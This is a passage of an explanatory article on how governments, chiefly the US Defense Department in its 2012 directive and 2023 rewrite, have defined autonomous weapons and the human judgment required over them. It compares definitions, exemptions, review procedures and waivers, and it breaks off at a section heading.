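# How governments have defined autonomous weapons since 2012

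## What an official definition of an autonomous weapon does

An autonomous weapon system, broadly defined, is a weapon that can pick out a target and attack it without further action by the person who switched it on. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both use the term in roughly this way (Lundgren and Wood, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The description fits machines that armed forces have owned for decades, including missile interceptors and even landmines. Since 2012 the United States, the United Kingdom, China, France and NATO have each published official texts on how they understand autonomy in weapons and what part people must keep in the use of force, and most have since changed their wording. No definition is generally accepted, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a study of how soldiers work with robots,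 though the American one is the most widely cited.

The wording of a definition matters because governments attach duties to it. A weapon that meets the definition may be forbidden or may need approval from a defence ministry's most senior officials, while one that falls just outside it goes through the usual approval process.

### One missile, two labels

On 27 August 2013, a B-1 bomber released a prototype of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) off the coast of southern California. According to DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), a news release from the Pentagon's research agency, the missile followed a planned route for about half the distance. It then switched to autonomous guidance, detected a moving, unmanned 260-foot ship with its own sensors and hit it with an inert warhead. In the New York Times article *Fearing Bombs That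 Can Pick Whom to Kill*, Markoff (2014) reported that the missile broke off communication with its operators midway and "decided which of three ships to attack".

DARPA described the aim of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) project as an autonomous missile, but the Pentagon classed LRASM as semi-autonomous, its category for weapons meant to engage only targets that a person has selected. NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, also calls the missile's guidance software semi-autonomous in *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*. The missile moved beyond testing long ago, and Newdick (2026) reported in *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles* that the Air Force is adding it to the last of its three bomber types.

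Officials can hold either view in good faith. The missile can be seen as carrying out a human decision, because the crew fires only after a person has determined that a certain ship, or group of ships, is to be attacked. It can also be seen as making its own decision, because in the last minutes of the flight its computer sorts through the ships in front of it and chooses one. Gubrud (2015), a physicist who campaigns against such weapons, took the second view in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The missile's computers compare radar and infrared signals with a database and score how well an unknown ship matches. Engineers have to set the threshold for attack below certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. To Gubrud that is a machine decision, whatever the crew intended. The label also mattered to him for a practical reason, since a weapon classed as autonomous would have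 had to pass a review by senior Pentagon officials.

### The steps of an attack

The dispute over LRASM is about one step in a longer sequence. A person or machine must find a possible target, identify it, select it for attack, engage it by firing and guiding the weapon, and assess the result. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, divide the work more finely, listing tracking, setting priorities, timing the shot and detonation separately. They argue that calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless without naming the task it performs alone. In long-range air combat, for example, a computer already finds and identifies aircraft that the pilot cannot see, the pilot still decides which to attack, and a homing missile guides itself to the target.

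Most official definitions depend on target selection, which is the hardest step to identify because it leaves so little to observe. It may happen in a headquarters hours before launch or in a missile's seeker seconds before impact.

Writers often describe the human role with three phrases. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban, defines a robotic weapon as having a human "in the loop" if it can select targets and use force only on a human command. The human is "on the loop" if the weapon does both itself while an operator watches and can override it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no human input.

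The line between supervised and fully autonomous weapons is not always clear. Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. That matters for systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. Scharre and Horowitz count at least 30 countries that operate or are developing such systems, and concede that the operator may not be able to stop a mistaken shot, only the shots after it.

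The term "in the loop" is also ambiguous. Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the 2012 US policy, told diplomats in Geneva that a machine with a human in the loop acts, then stops and waits for a person, according to CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). A homing missile doesn't stop and wait in flight, but Scharre and Horowitz still count it as in the loop because a person chose the target before firing.

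Two weapons that destroy radars illustrate this reasoning. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to know of a particular radar before firing or the missile is wasted. The Israeli Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, so it can search a wide area and dive on any enemy radar that matches its settings. Its seeker need not be more sophisticated than the HARM's, but the longer flight changes the person's decision from "destroy that radar" to "destroy whatever radars turn up there". LRASM fits neither description well. Its crew has an enemy ship or fleet in mind, but the Navy designed it to work from imprecise information about the target's location, so it has to do some searching itself.

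### Definition, rule and procedure

Official texts combine a definition of which weapons count as autonomous, a rule on what people must or must not do with them, and a procedure for who checks and when. These are easier to judge separately. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the US Department of Defense directive that set American policy, puts the definition in a glossary. Its rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its procedure is a review by three senior officials. The rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons, but the review mostly does not, so it mattered whether LRASM was labeled semi-autonomous.

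An official definition can decide which weapons a law bans. In a hypothetical country, parliament bans autonomous weapons outright and leaves the ministry of defence to define them. The country's forces own a drone whose pilot fires every shot by remote control, a missile that flies toward a warship's reported position and finds the ship with its own radar, and a second drone that circles for hours and dives on any radar that switches on. The ministry's definition determines which of these the forces must give up.

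| The ministry's definition | Banned | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with no human action after launch | Missile, circling drone | Piloted drone |
| Attacks targets that no person chose | Circling drone | Piloted drone, missile |
| Understands a commander's intent and works out how to fulfil it | Nothing | All three |

The number of permitted weapons rises from one to three even though Parliament never changes the ban. A much milder law, requiring tests and a minister's signature for every autonomous weapon, would constrain the ministry more under the top definition than the ban does under the bottom one. Narrowing a definition has the opposite effect when the definition describes an exempt class. If "semi-autonomous" weapons may skip review, a narrower definition of "semi-autonomous" means that more weapons must be reviewed.

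In June 2013 a British minister told the House of Commons that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). He added that such systems did not yet exist and might never exist. A government gives up nothing when it makes a promise of that kind, though the promise may restrict it later.

Lundgren and Wood object to definitions written so that nothing meets them. Scharre and Horowitz, by contrast, wrote in 2015 that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, so a definition that includes large numbers of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong". They reasoned that a definition broad enough to include one of the first homing weapons, a German torpedo from the Second World War that steered toward propeller noise, misses whatever people find alarming about the future. Gubrud instead defined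 autonomy broadly, as operating without further human intervention, and then listed the weapons that a treaty should leave alone or merely restrict, such as defences against incoming munitions. That order seems better, at least for anyone trying to find out what a government has allowed, because readers can see and dispute an exemption on a list but can easily miss one built into a definition.

### Four questions for any text

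Governments' texts differ in length, purpose and legal force, but the same four questions can be put to each of them.

1. What must the machine do to count?
2. What human role must be absent?
3. Does the test turn on what the weapon can do, or on how people mean to use it?
4. What follows if it counts?

A definition can require as little of the machine as striking whatever sets off a sensor, or as much as understanding orders. Some writers also want it to include learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood warn that including learning settles the policy argument in advance, because a weapon that rewrites its own program in use almost certainly cannot pass the testing that armed forces require.

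Weapons also vary in how much control people keep over them. The American definition counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A definition limited to weapons that no one can stop would exclude most missile defences.

The 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon by capability, as one that "can select and engage targets" without further human intervention, but defines a semi-autonomous weapon by intention, as one "intended to only engage" targets a person has selected. LRASM, a missile able to choose among ships, arguably meets both definitions when the crew firing it means it to hit a particular ship. Scharre and Horowitz proposed wording both definitions in terms of intention, arguing that the doctrine for using a weapon matters as much as its seeker. But an outsider could not verify the intention by inspecting the missile, and new orders could move a weapon from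 one class to the other without any change to the weapon itself. Gubrud objected that if a weapon operating alone does what its users intended, that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)".

A weapon that meets an official definition may be banned, require an extra signature or more testing, or be treated no differently. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark complained to a British parliamentary inquiry that diplomats arguing about what autonomy means often overlook what follows from meeting the definition, and whether a weapon should be allowed at all.

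### The law that applies whatever the label

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs every attack, with or without a definition of autonomy. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review new weapons for legality. The United States never ratified that protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

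Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons could not obey these rules because a robot could not read people's intentions, and so could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence expected proportionality and distinction to be "particularly problematic" for machines, but thought some autonomous operation "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to tell apart and little else is around. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Human Rights Watch was mostly discussing people in towns and the ministry was discussing targets such as tanks or ships in the open. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, traces much of the disagreement over legality to an unstated disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

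### A ban proposal and a phrase, 2012 to 2013

*Losing Humanity*, a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, came out on 19 November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued its directive. In the accompanying release, Human Rights Watch (2012) urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them, and the report cited experts who thought they could be built within 20 to 30 years. The report and the directive used nearly the same core idea, a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, but Human Rights Watch wanted such weapons banned, while the Pentagon set up an approval process for them.

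British ministers had promised that weapons would always be "under human control". Article 36, a small British group that shares its name with the provision on weapons reviews, replied in *Killer Robots* (April 2013) that this promise meant little without more detail, because even a fully autonomous weapon has a human who sets the limits of its mission. The paper also cited the 2011 doctrine note, in which the ministry called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and judged that such a weapon could be legal.

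Article 36 asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least these requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason a particular object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects.
- **Action:** a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** those who weigh the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

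Under a requirement of meaningful human control, one attack could include several objects, but control would no longer be meaningful if the weapon went on to further attacks that each needed separate consideration. This approach starts with the rule and forbids any weapon that cannot meet it, so the definition of autonomy matters less.

The phrase spread faster than the requirements Article 36 had attached to it. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported. Researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether the control applied to a weapon, to certain of its functions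 or to each strike. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, kept the demand for informed human decisions but replaced Article 36's accountability requirement with testing and training. They also referred more loosely to decisions about "the use of weapons". The phrase was still in use in 2026, when it appeared in the title of ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a warning to states published that November.

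States took up autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons its members consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, its 117 member states agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts the following May. They chose the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" without defining it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Missile Systems and Human Control* records that a year later they agreed by consensus to continue. Consensus lets a single government block a decision. In November 2026 the members again did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed to opposition from the United States and Russia.

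## The United States: the 2012 directive and its 2023 rewrite

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the first policy on autonomy in weapons published by any government, on 21 November 2012. Apart from a clerical update in 2017, it remained unchanged until Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a new version on 25 January 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 has since ordered another revision. The 2012 and 2023 versions bind only the Department of Defense, so they do not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

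### How the 2012 directive works

The Department of Defense classified weapons by what a person decides before they fire. Its category of autonomous weapons included human-supervised ones, which an operator can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a person has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon may, by itself, find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones a person has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, provided that a person keeps control over the decision to select targets. The class also includes homing missiles that lock on to their target only after launch, as long as the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the intended target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

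The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire. For other weapons, designers must allow for appropriate levels of human judgment, and developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

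These duties apply to all the categories. The category matters for approval, because the following uses need only the ordinary procurement process:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** may apply any kind of force to any target, including people. On an uncrewed platform, they must be designed so that if communications fail they do not go on to attack targets that no authorized person had selected.
- **Human-supervised autonomous weapons** may defend bases and vehicles that have people in them against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle. They may not select humans as targets.
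- **Autonomous weapons in general** may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

Any other use went to senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, all had to approve the weapon before formal development began and again before the forces fielded it. The five checks before development mostly concerned design: room for human judgment, attacks that end within the intended time, protection against failures, a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. The six checks before fielding required results, including completed tests, trained operators, controls they understood and a full legal review. In an "urgent military operational need", the three officials could jointly ask the deputy secretary to waive these checks, apart from the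 legal review.

Whether a weapon needs senior approval depends on its intended use as well as its hardware. A warship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision doesn't need it. If the Navy wanted the same gun to select people on a quay as targets, it would need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

### Why the Pentagon wrote it

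Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive. According to *US killer robot policy*, a 2013 article by Gubrud on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Pentagon convened the group in the spring of 2011 and the directive followed 18 months later. The directive therefore can't have been a response to the Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban, which had come out two days earlier.

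The United States gave its fullest official account of the group's reasons later, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks. The group had looked at how the armed forces had already used autonomy, what had gone wrong, and what might come next. The paper draws one lesson from studies of Patriot air-defence missiles that shot down friendly aircraft. Operator error was often the cause, and better training and closer attention to procedure could have prevented it.

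That history helps explain why so much of the directive concerns training, displays, sabotage and software faults, and why its stated purpose is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements". The American paper gives accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces as examples. It also includes attacks on approved targets when the facts have changed since approval, for example because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire, which is why the directive has a rule about finishing within the intended time.

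Gubrud suspected that the directive was also meant to overcome resistance inside the armed forces. He cites a 2003 meeting, recounted by the Navy scientist John Canning, at which senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected to autonomous weapons because they didn't think robots could follow the law of war. He also cites a 2012 report in which the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, complained of "material obstacles within the Department that are inhibiting the broad acceptance of autonomy". Carter commissioned that report and then signed the directive. This evidence is circumstantial, and it doesn't contradict the official account, since conditions for approval can both prevent accidents and show developers how to get a weapon accepted.

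### A moratorium or a green light

Readers disagreed at once about what the Pentagon had permitted. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described the directive as in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, with the possibility of waivers. On this reading, the directive banned lethal force by such weapons for up to ten years unless senior officials approved an exception after review. Spencer Ackerman of Wired also thought the Pentagon was being careful. Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy*, a campaign round-up of reactions, quotes him as writing that the Pentagon wanted to avoid any case in which a deadly robot "effectively automatizes the decision to harm a human being".

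Six days after the signing, Gubrud (2012) posted *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in which he approved of the directive's choice to count a weapon as autonomous even if a person is watching and can override it. He summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men". But he noticed that the Pentagon had written guidelines for approving weapons that do target people, which suggested that approval would not be extraordinary.

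By the following year he was calling the policy "full speed ahead". A Defense Department spokesman had told him that the ten-year expiry date was routine for directives and that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything".

Gubrud was right that the directive's wording does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons. It lists uses that need only ordinary approval and sets out how to get approval for the others, and none of the eleven checks concerns whether the target is a person. Human Rights Watch read the directive as a moratorium because it treated the second route as an exception to a prohibition, but the directive contains no such prohibition.

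But "moratorium" better described what happened next. By 2022 no weapon was publicly known to have gone through senior review. That year Gregory Allen, a Washington policy researcher, argued in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the armed forces misunderstood their own rules. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, had said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle". Two months later General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, had said much the same about lethal force against people. Allen replied that no Pentagon policy required this, and that the directive expressly exempted some of the applications Pelini thought it forbade.

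Two officers' remarks show that a permissive text could restrain at least those officers who had heard about a ban and not looked for the exemptions, though the remarks don't prove that anyone cancelled a weapon because of a misreading. Clarifying the text would remove that restraint without changing any rules.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive did not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons would meet the standard. American officials later explained that they had chosen not to give a general answer to such questions.

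In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, a statement delivered in Geneva on 11 April 2016, Meier (2016) told the other delegations that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of future systems. He called the rival phrase, "meaningful human control", subjective and hard to understand. He argued that the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's design and use, so it was more useful to talk about judgment than about the moment when someone decides to fire. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, reported that the Americans argued that no "one size fits all" standard existed and that states needed "flexible policy standards". The group objected that it was unclear how little human judgment the United States would accept in an individual attack.

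The 2018 paper described "appropriate" as "a flexible term" and said the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. It argued that less human involvement is sometimes better, as with the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defences, which hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. It also said that the drafters had made a "deliberate decision" to permit weapons programmed to make targeting decisions.

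The paper uses two examples to argue for "judgment" over "control". In the first, an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the computer recommends a strike controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. In the second, an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the aircraft does what the pilot wants.

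These examples show that having a person pull the trigger isn't enough. They do little to weaken the demand Article 36 actually made in 2013, which required operators to know about the target and the surrounding area before acting. The person pressing the button would fail that test too. The American wording also leaves outsiders unable to say which weapon would break the rule. Because the standard is so flexible, the directive's practical limits come from its definitions, which determine who must ask for permission, and from the officials who grant it.

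### What prompted the rewrite

The Pentagon revised the directive when it did because the 2012 text was due to lapse on 21 November 2022, ten years after it took effect. The new version came out about two months after that date. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision and Scharre's co-author in 2015, had said in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that directives need "a certain relook every 10 years". When the new text appeared, he told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, according to the defence news site Breaking Defense.

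The deadline doesn't explain the content of the 2023 rewrite, however, because the Pentagon had met an earlier five-year deadline, in 2017, by changing only titles and references. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gave two further reasons, changes in the department and "changes in the world", but did not explain the second.

The department had changed since 2012. In 2018 the Pentagon split the acquisition under secretary's job in two, so one of the three required signatures belonged to a post that no longer existed. It adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and set up a chief digital and AI office in 2022. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, Horowitz said the wish to bring the AI policies into the directive was "part of the motivation" for the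 update. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own news report, quotes an unnamed official who expected AI to play "an increasing role" in a range of systems.

Horowitz also wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to read the text the same way. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a clause-by-clause commentary on the 2023 directive, Scharre (2023) notes that the 2012 version set up a review without explaining how to start it or whom to ask whether a weapon needed it. He inferred from the number of clarifications that people in the department had been asking for guidance. Allen had published his own list of requested clarifications in 2022, and the Pentagon later made several of them, including a flow chart of who needs review. It did not add the definition of "AI-enabled" he had requested.

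The Pentagon may also have wanted to get autonomous weapons into service faster, but this motive is harder to document than the bureaucratic ones. Klare (2023) inferred it in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, written for the Arms Control Association, from the directive's text and the prototypes the armed forces were testing. No official said so outright, though Horowitz came fairly close in 2022 when he described the challenge of the coming decade as keeping the strong parts of the policy while speeding up adoption of the technology.

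### The two texts side by side

In the table below, a change is "wider" if it lets more weapons go ahead without senior approval or loosens the checks on them, and "narrower" if it does the opposite. The 2023 wording comes from the current Department of Defense directive.

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intervenes | "Human operator"; an operator is a person | "Operator"; an operator is a person | Neutral |
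| Target selection | Determination that a target is to be engaged | Identification of a target for engagement | Unclear |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group; excludes classes and types of target | Narrower |
| Weapons with an autonomous mode | No express rule | Need review unless another exemption applies | Narrower |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not move on to unselected targets | No such rule | Slightly wider |
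| Defence of crewed sites and vehicles | "Static" defence of sites, "onboard" defence of vehicles | Adds networked defence from elsewhere | Wider |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt if supervised and aimed at equipment | Wider |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints | Narrower |
| Purpose of testing | "Ensure" that weapons work as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do | Wider |
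| Modified weapons | General duty not to stray outside the exemptions | New review if the changes are substantial | Narrower |
| Claiming an exemption | No required record | Written record before development and before fielding | Narrower |
| Waiver | Three officials ask jointly; legal review protected | Any one of four may ask; no express protection | Wider |
| AI principles | None | Five principles and an AI strategy apply | Mostly neutral |
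| Working group | None | Advises programmes and reviewers | Neutral in rule |

### The definitions

The 2023 directive dropped "human" before "operator", but its glossary still defines an operator as a person, as the 2012 glossary did. The abstract of *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a journal article on the revision, highlights the deletion, which looks alarming without the glossary definition. The only difference between the two definitions is that the new one covers a person who operates "a platform or weapon system", while the old one mentioned only a weapon system.

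The new definition of "specific target group" matters far more. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from review because a person has selected its targets, so the meaning of "group" determines how loosely a person may select. The 2012 directive did not define the term, and Human Rights Watch took semi-autonomous weapons to include those sent against "types of targets". On that reading, a drone told to destroy any tank of a certain model would be exempt, because a person had chosen the model. The 2023 glossary rules out that reading by counting a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships as a specific target group, but not a model of tank.

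This answers a question Gubrud raised in 2013. In the mid-2000s Lockheed Martin had been developing small missiles, for the Air Force and the Army, that would fly to an area and wander in search of tanks, rocket launchers, radars or people. Gubrud couldn't tell whether such a weapon would be autonomous or semi-autonomous under the 2012 directive. Under the 2023 text it is clearly autonomous, because its users choose the kinds of target and the missile chooses the individual ones. Scharre called the definition the most significant clarification in the new text, because it goes to the core of what an autonomous weapon is.

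The definition doesn't limit the size of a target group or how widely it may be spread out. LRASM, the anti-ship missile whose label was much disputed, fits the definition as long as the crew intends to attack a particular flotilla.

The change to "target selection" is the hardest to judge. The 2012 directive defined it as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", which is a decision. The 2023 version defines it as the identification of a target "for engagement", which sounds more like recognition. On a strict reading, software that identifies a target for attack has already selected it, so more weapons count as autonomous. On a loose reading, a person who only points out a target has selected it, even without deciding that it should be attacked, so a weapon that makes that decision might count as semi-autonomous.

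The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon makes the loose reading difficult because it still requires an operator to control "the decision to select" targets. It also allows the machine to identify "potential targets", which counts against the strict reading. The change most likely makes no difference in practice, but it would have been better to keep the clearer word. Neither Scharre nor Human Rights Watch commented on the change.

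In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz proposed wording the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in terms of intention. The Pentagon did not adopt the proposal, so the same missile can still meet both definitions. The new flow chart resolves such cases by exempting any weapon "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system".

### The exemptions

The 2012 exemption for supervised defences covered weapons near the people they protected. Scharre, who is well placed to know what the drafters meant, explains that someone nearby could physically shut the weapon down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text extends the exemption to "networked defense", in which the weapon may be elsewhere and the operator supervises it over a data link.

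According to Breaking Defense, this suits the Pentagon's wish to spread out its defences and connect them by network. The site also argues that the weapon may still fire if the network goes down and nobody is on site. The directive is less definite. It requires supervised weapons to be designed so that operators can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, which is hard to reconcile with a link that fails under jamming. But no clause states what a networked weapon must do when its link is cut, and the person who could have switched it off by hand may now be far away. The risk is real, since Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003, as Breaking Defense points out.

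A second addition covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Before 2023, putting a supervised autonomous defence on an uncrewed ship required senior approval. It no longer does, as long as the weapon selects equipment and not people. Scharre noticed that the drafters had left out a condition that applies to crewed ships, where a defensive weapon is exempt only for "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks.

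Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because nearly any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as defending the drone. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for protection. If the dog wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight as long as it did not target humans, even though tanks usually have humans inside.

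The directive's literal wording allows Kallenborn's reading. The other duties would still apply, including operator supervision, human judgment and the law of war, so the robot dog could not simply roam the battlefield on its own. But three senior officials would not have to review the weapon first. Neither the ten-year deadline nor the AI principles required this change, and it is the clearest case in the rewrite of the Pentagon permitting something it had previously held back for review.

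The 2023 version also dropped the lost-communications rule from the same passage. The 2012 version exempted an armed drone from senior review only if it was designed not to start choosing new targets after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 version exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone programmed to find and attack targets by itself when jammed has such a mode, so it needs senior review unless it fits one of the defensive exemptions.

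Most of the old protection therefore survives in a different form, but the directive no longer tells designers how to handle a predictable failure. The old rule covered what a drone would do without its link, whereas the new condition depends on what its builders intended, so a drone with an oversight in its software could meet the new condition while breaking the old rule. The new condition is broader in one respect, because it applies to crewed aircraft and ships as well as drones. Weapons such as Patriot and Aegis, which have more and less autonomous modes, now plainly need review if they don't qualify as defensive.

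### Limits, tests and paperwork

The 2012 directive limited an attack only in time. The 2023 version adds geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field a weapon that is unbounded in time and space, and Human Rights Watch welcomed the addition. The addition narrows what designers may build, but the commander's and operator's intentions set the limits and the text sets no maximum, so a commander may choose to search a whole sea.

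The approvers' checklist also grew, from eleven items to fourteen. One new item requires the weapon's design and the plan for using it to account for risks to "non-targets". Scharre thought this important because the main worry about such weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. Another new item requires tests to have shown, before fielding, that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Reviewers also now check that a design minimizes both the probability and the consequences of failures, whereas they used to check for one "or" the other.

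Other wording became softer. In the 2012 text, testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while in the 2023 text they "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Human Rights Watch and Klare both point out that the newer phrase occurs six times in 2023 and never in 2012. The glossary adds that minimizing failure means reducing it to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, not avoiding all risk by never firing.

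This lowers the standard on paper, but nobody could have met the old one in practice. Human Rights Watch had itself argued in 2013 that testing could hardly prove a weapon safe in all circumstances. The new text leaves open how much confidence is sufficient, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

The 2012 directive barred commanders from modifying weapons to operate outside its exemptions without approval, and it required new testing after later changes. But it didn't specify when a modified weapon that had already passed review needed approval again. Gubrud warned in 2013 that a semi-autonomous weapon might need only "a trivial modification" to work without its operator. Since 2023, a non-autonomous weapon that becomes autonomous has needed senior review unless it is exempt. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review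 if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ".

Allen had written that machine-learning software needs frequent retraining, and he worried that repeating the whole review at each update could become an insurmountable barrier. The word "substantially" exempts routine updates, but the directive doesn't specify who in the Pentagon decides which updates are routine.

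Under the 2023 directive, procurement rules must require officials to document that a weapon is exempt from senior review, before development and again before fielding. The 2012 directive referred to the procurement rules, but nothing in the procurement process required officials to consider whether a weapon needed that review. Scharre described the new requirement as creating a box to tick. It is one of the more useful restrictions in the rewrite, although the records need not be public.

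The new definition of "fielding" also makes the directive slightly stricter, because it includes prototypes once the forces put them into operational use. Experiments are still outside the directive's scope. Horowitz stressed that it "does not, does not, cover" the science and technology phase, and Breaking Defense noted that the most advanced autonomous programmes were still in that phase.

The 2023 rewrite added the department's AI principles, which require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles had already been department policy since 2020, and Horowitz pointed out that any system using AI had to follow them, weapon or not. Scharre notes that it was unclear how they related to the autonomy directive until the rewrite included them. Reviewers must now check that systems follow them.

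The working group prepares cases for the senior officials and advises programmes on whether they need review, but it cannot approve or block a weapon. Its members come from the Joint Staff and the offices that deal with policy, procurement, research, testing, law and AI. Klare told Breaking Defense that the procedures were meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", since they would now know which criteria to satisfy. Human Rights Watch agreed that the greater detail might speed up development. Both may be right, but a clear procedure would also make it harder for anyone to claim that they did not know where to seek approval.

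### The waiver

The 2012 directive required the two under secretaries and the chairman to request a waiver together. The 2023 version changed "and" to "or", so any one of four officials can ask the deputy secretary alone. It also replaced the chairman with the vice chairman, both in this provision and among the reviewers. The new text expressly lets the deputy secretary waive the approvals as well as the other requirements. The old text referred only to the section that set out the review, which left unclear whether the approvals could be waived along with the checks.

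The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct one whenever they buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The 2012 version included a similar duty, so the drafters in effect removed one of two safeguards. A waiver can now remove the legal check that the services must complete, in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel, as part of the senior review. After a waiver, a service could presumably rely on its own lawyers for a weapon that three senior officials had not examined.

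In both versions of the directive, the waiver does not cover the requirement to allow human judgment or the general duty to test. It is therefore narrower than critics have sometimes suggested. Human Rights Watch, for example, wrote in 2013 that only the legal review would remain mandatory. A waived weapon must still formally meet both requirements, but no senior official checks that it does before the forces use it.

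### "Not a major policy change"

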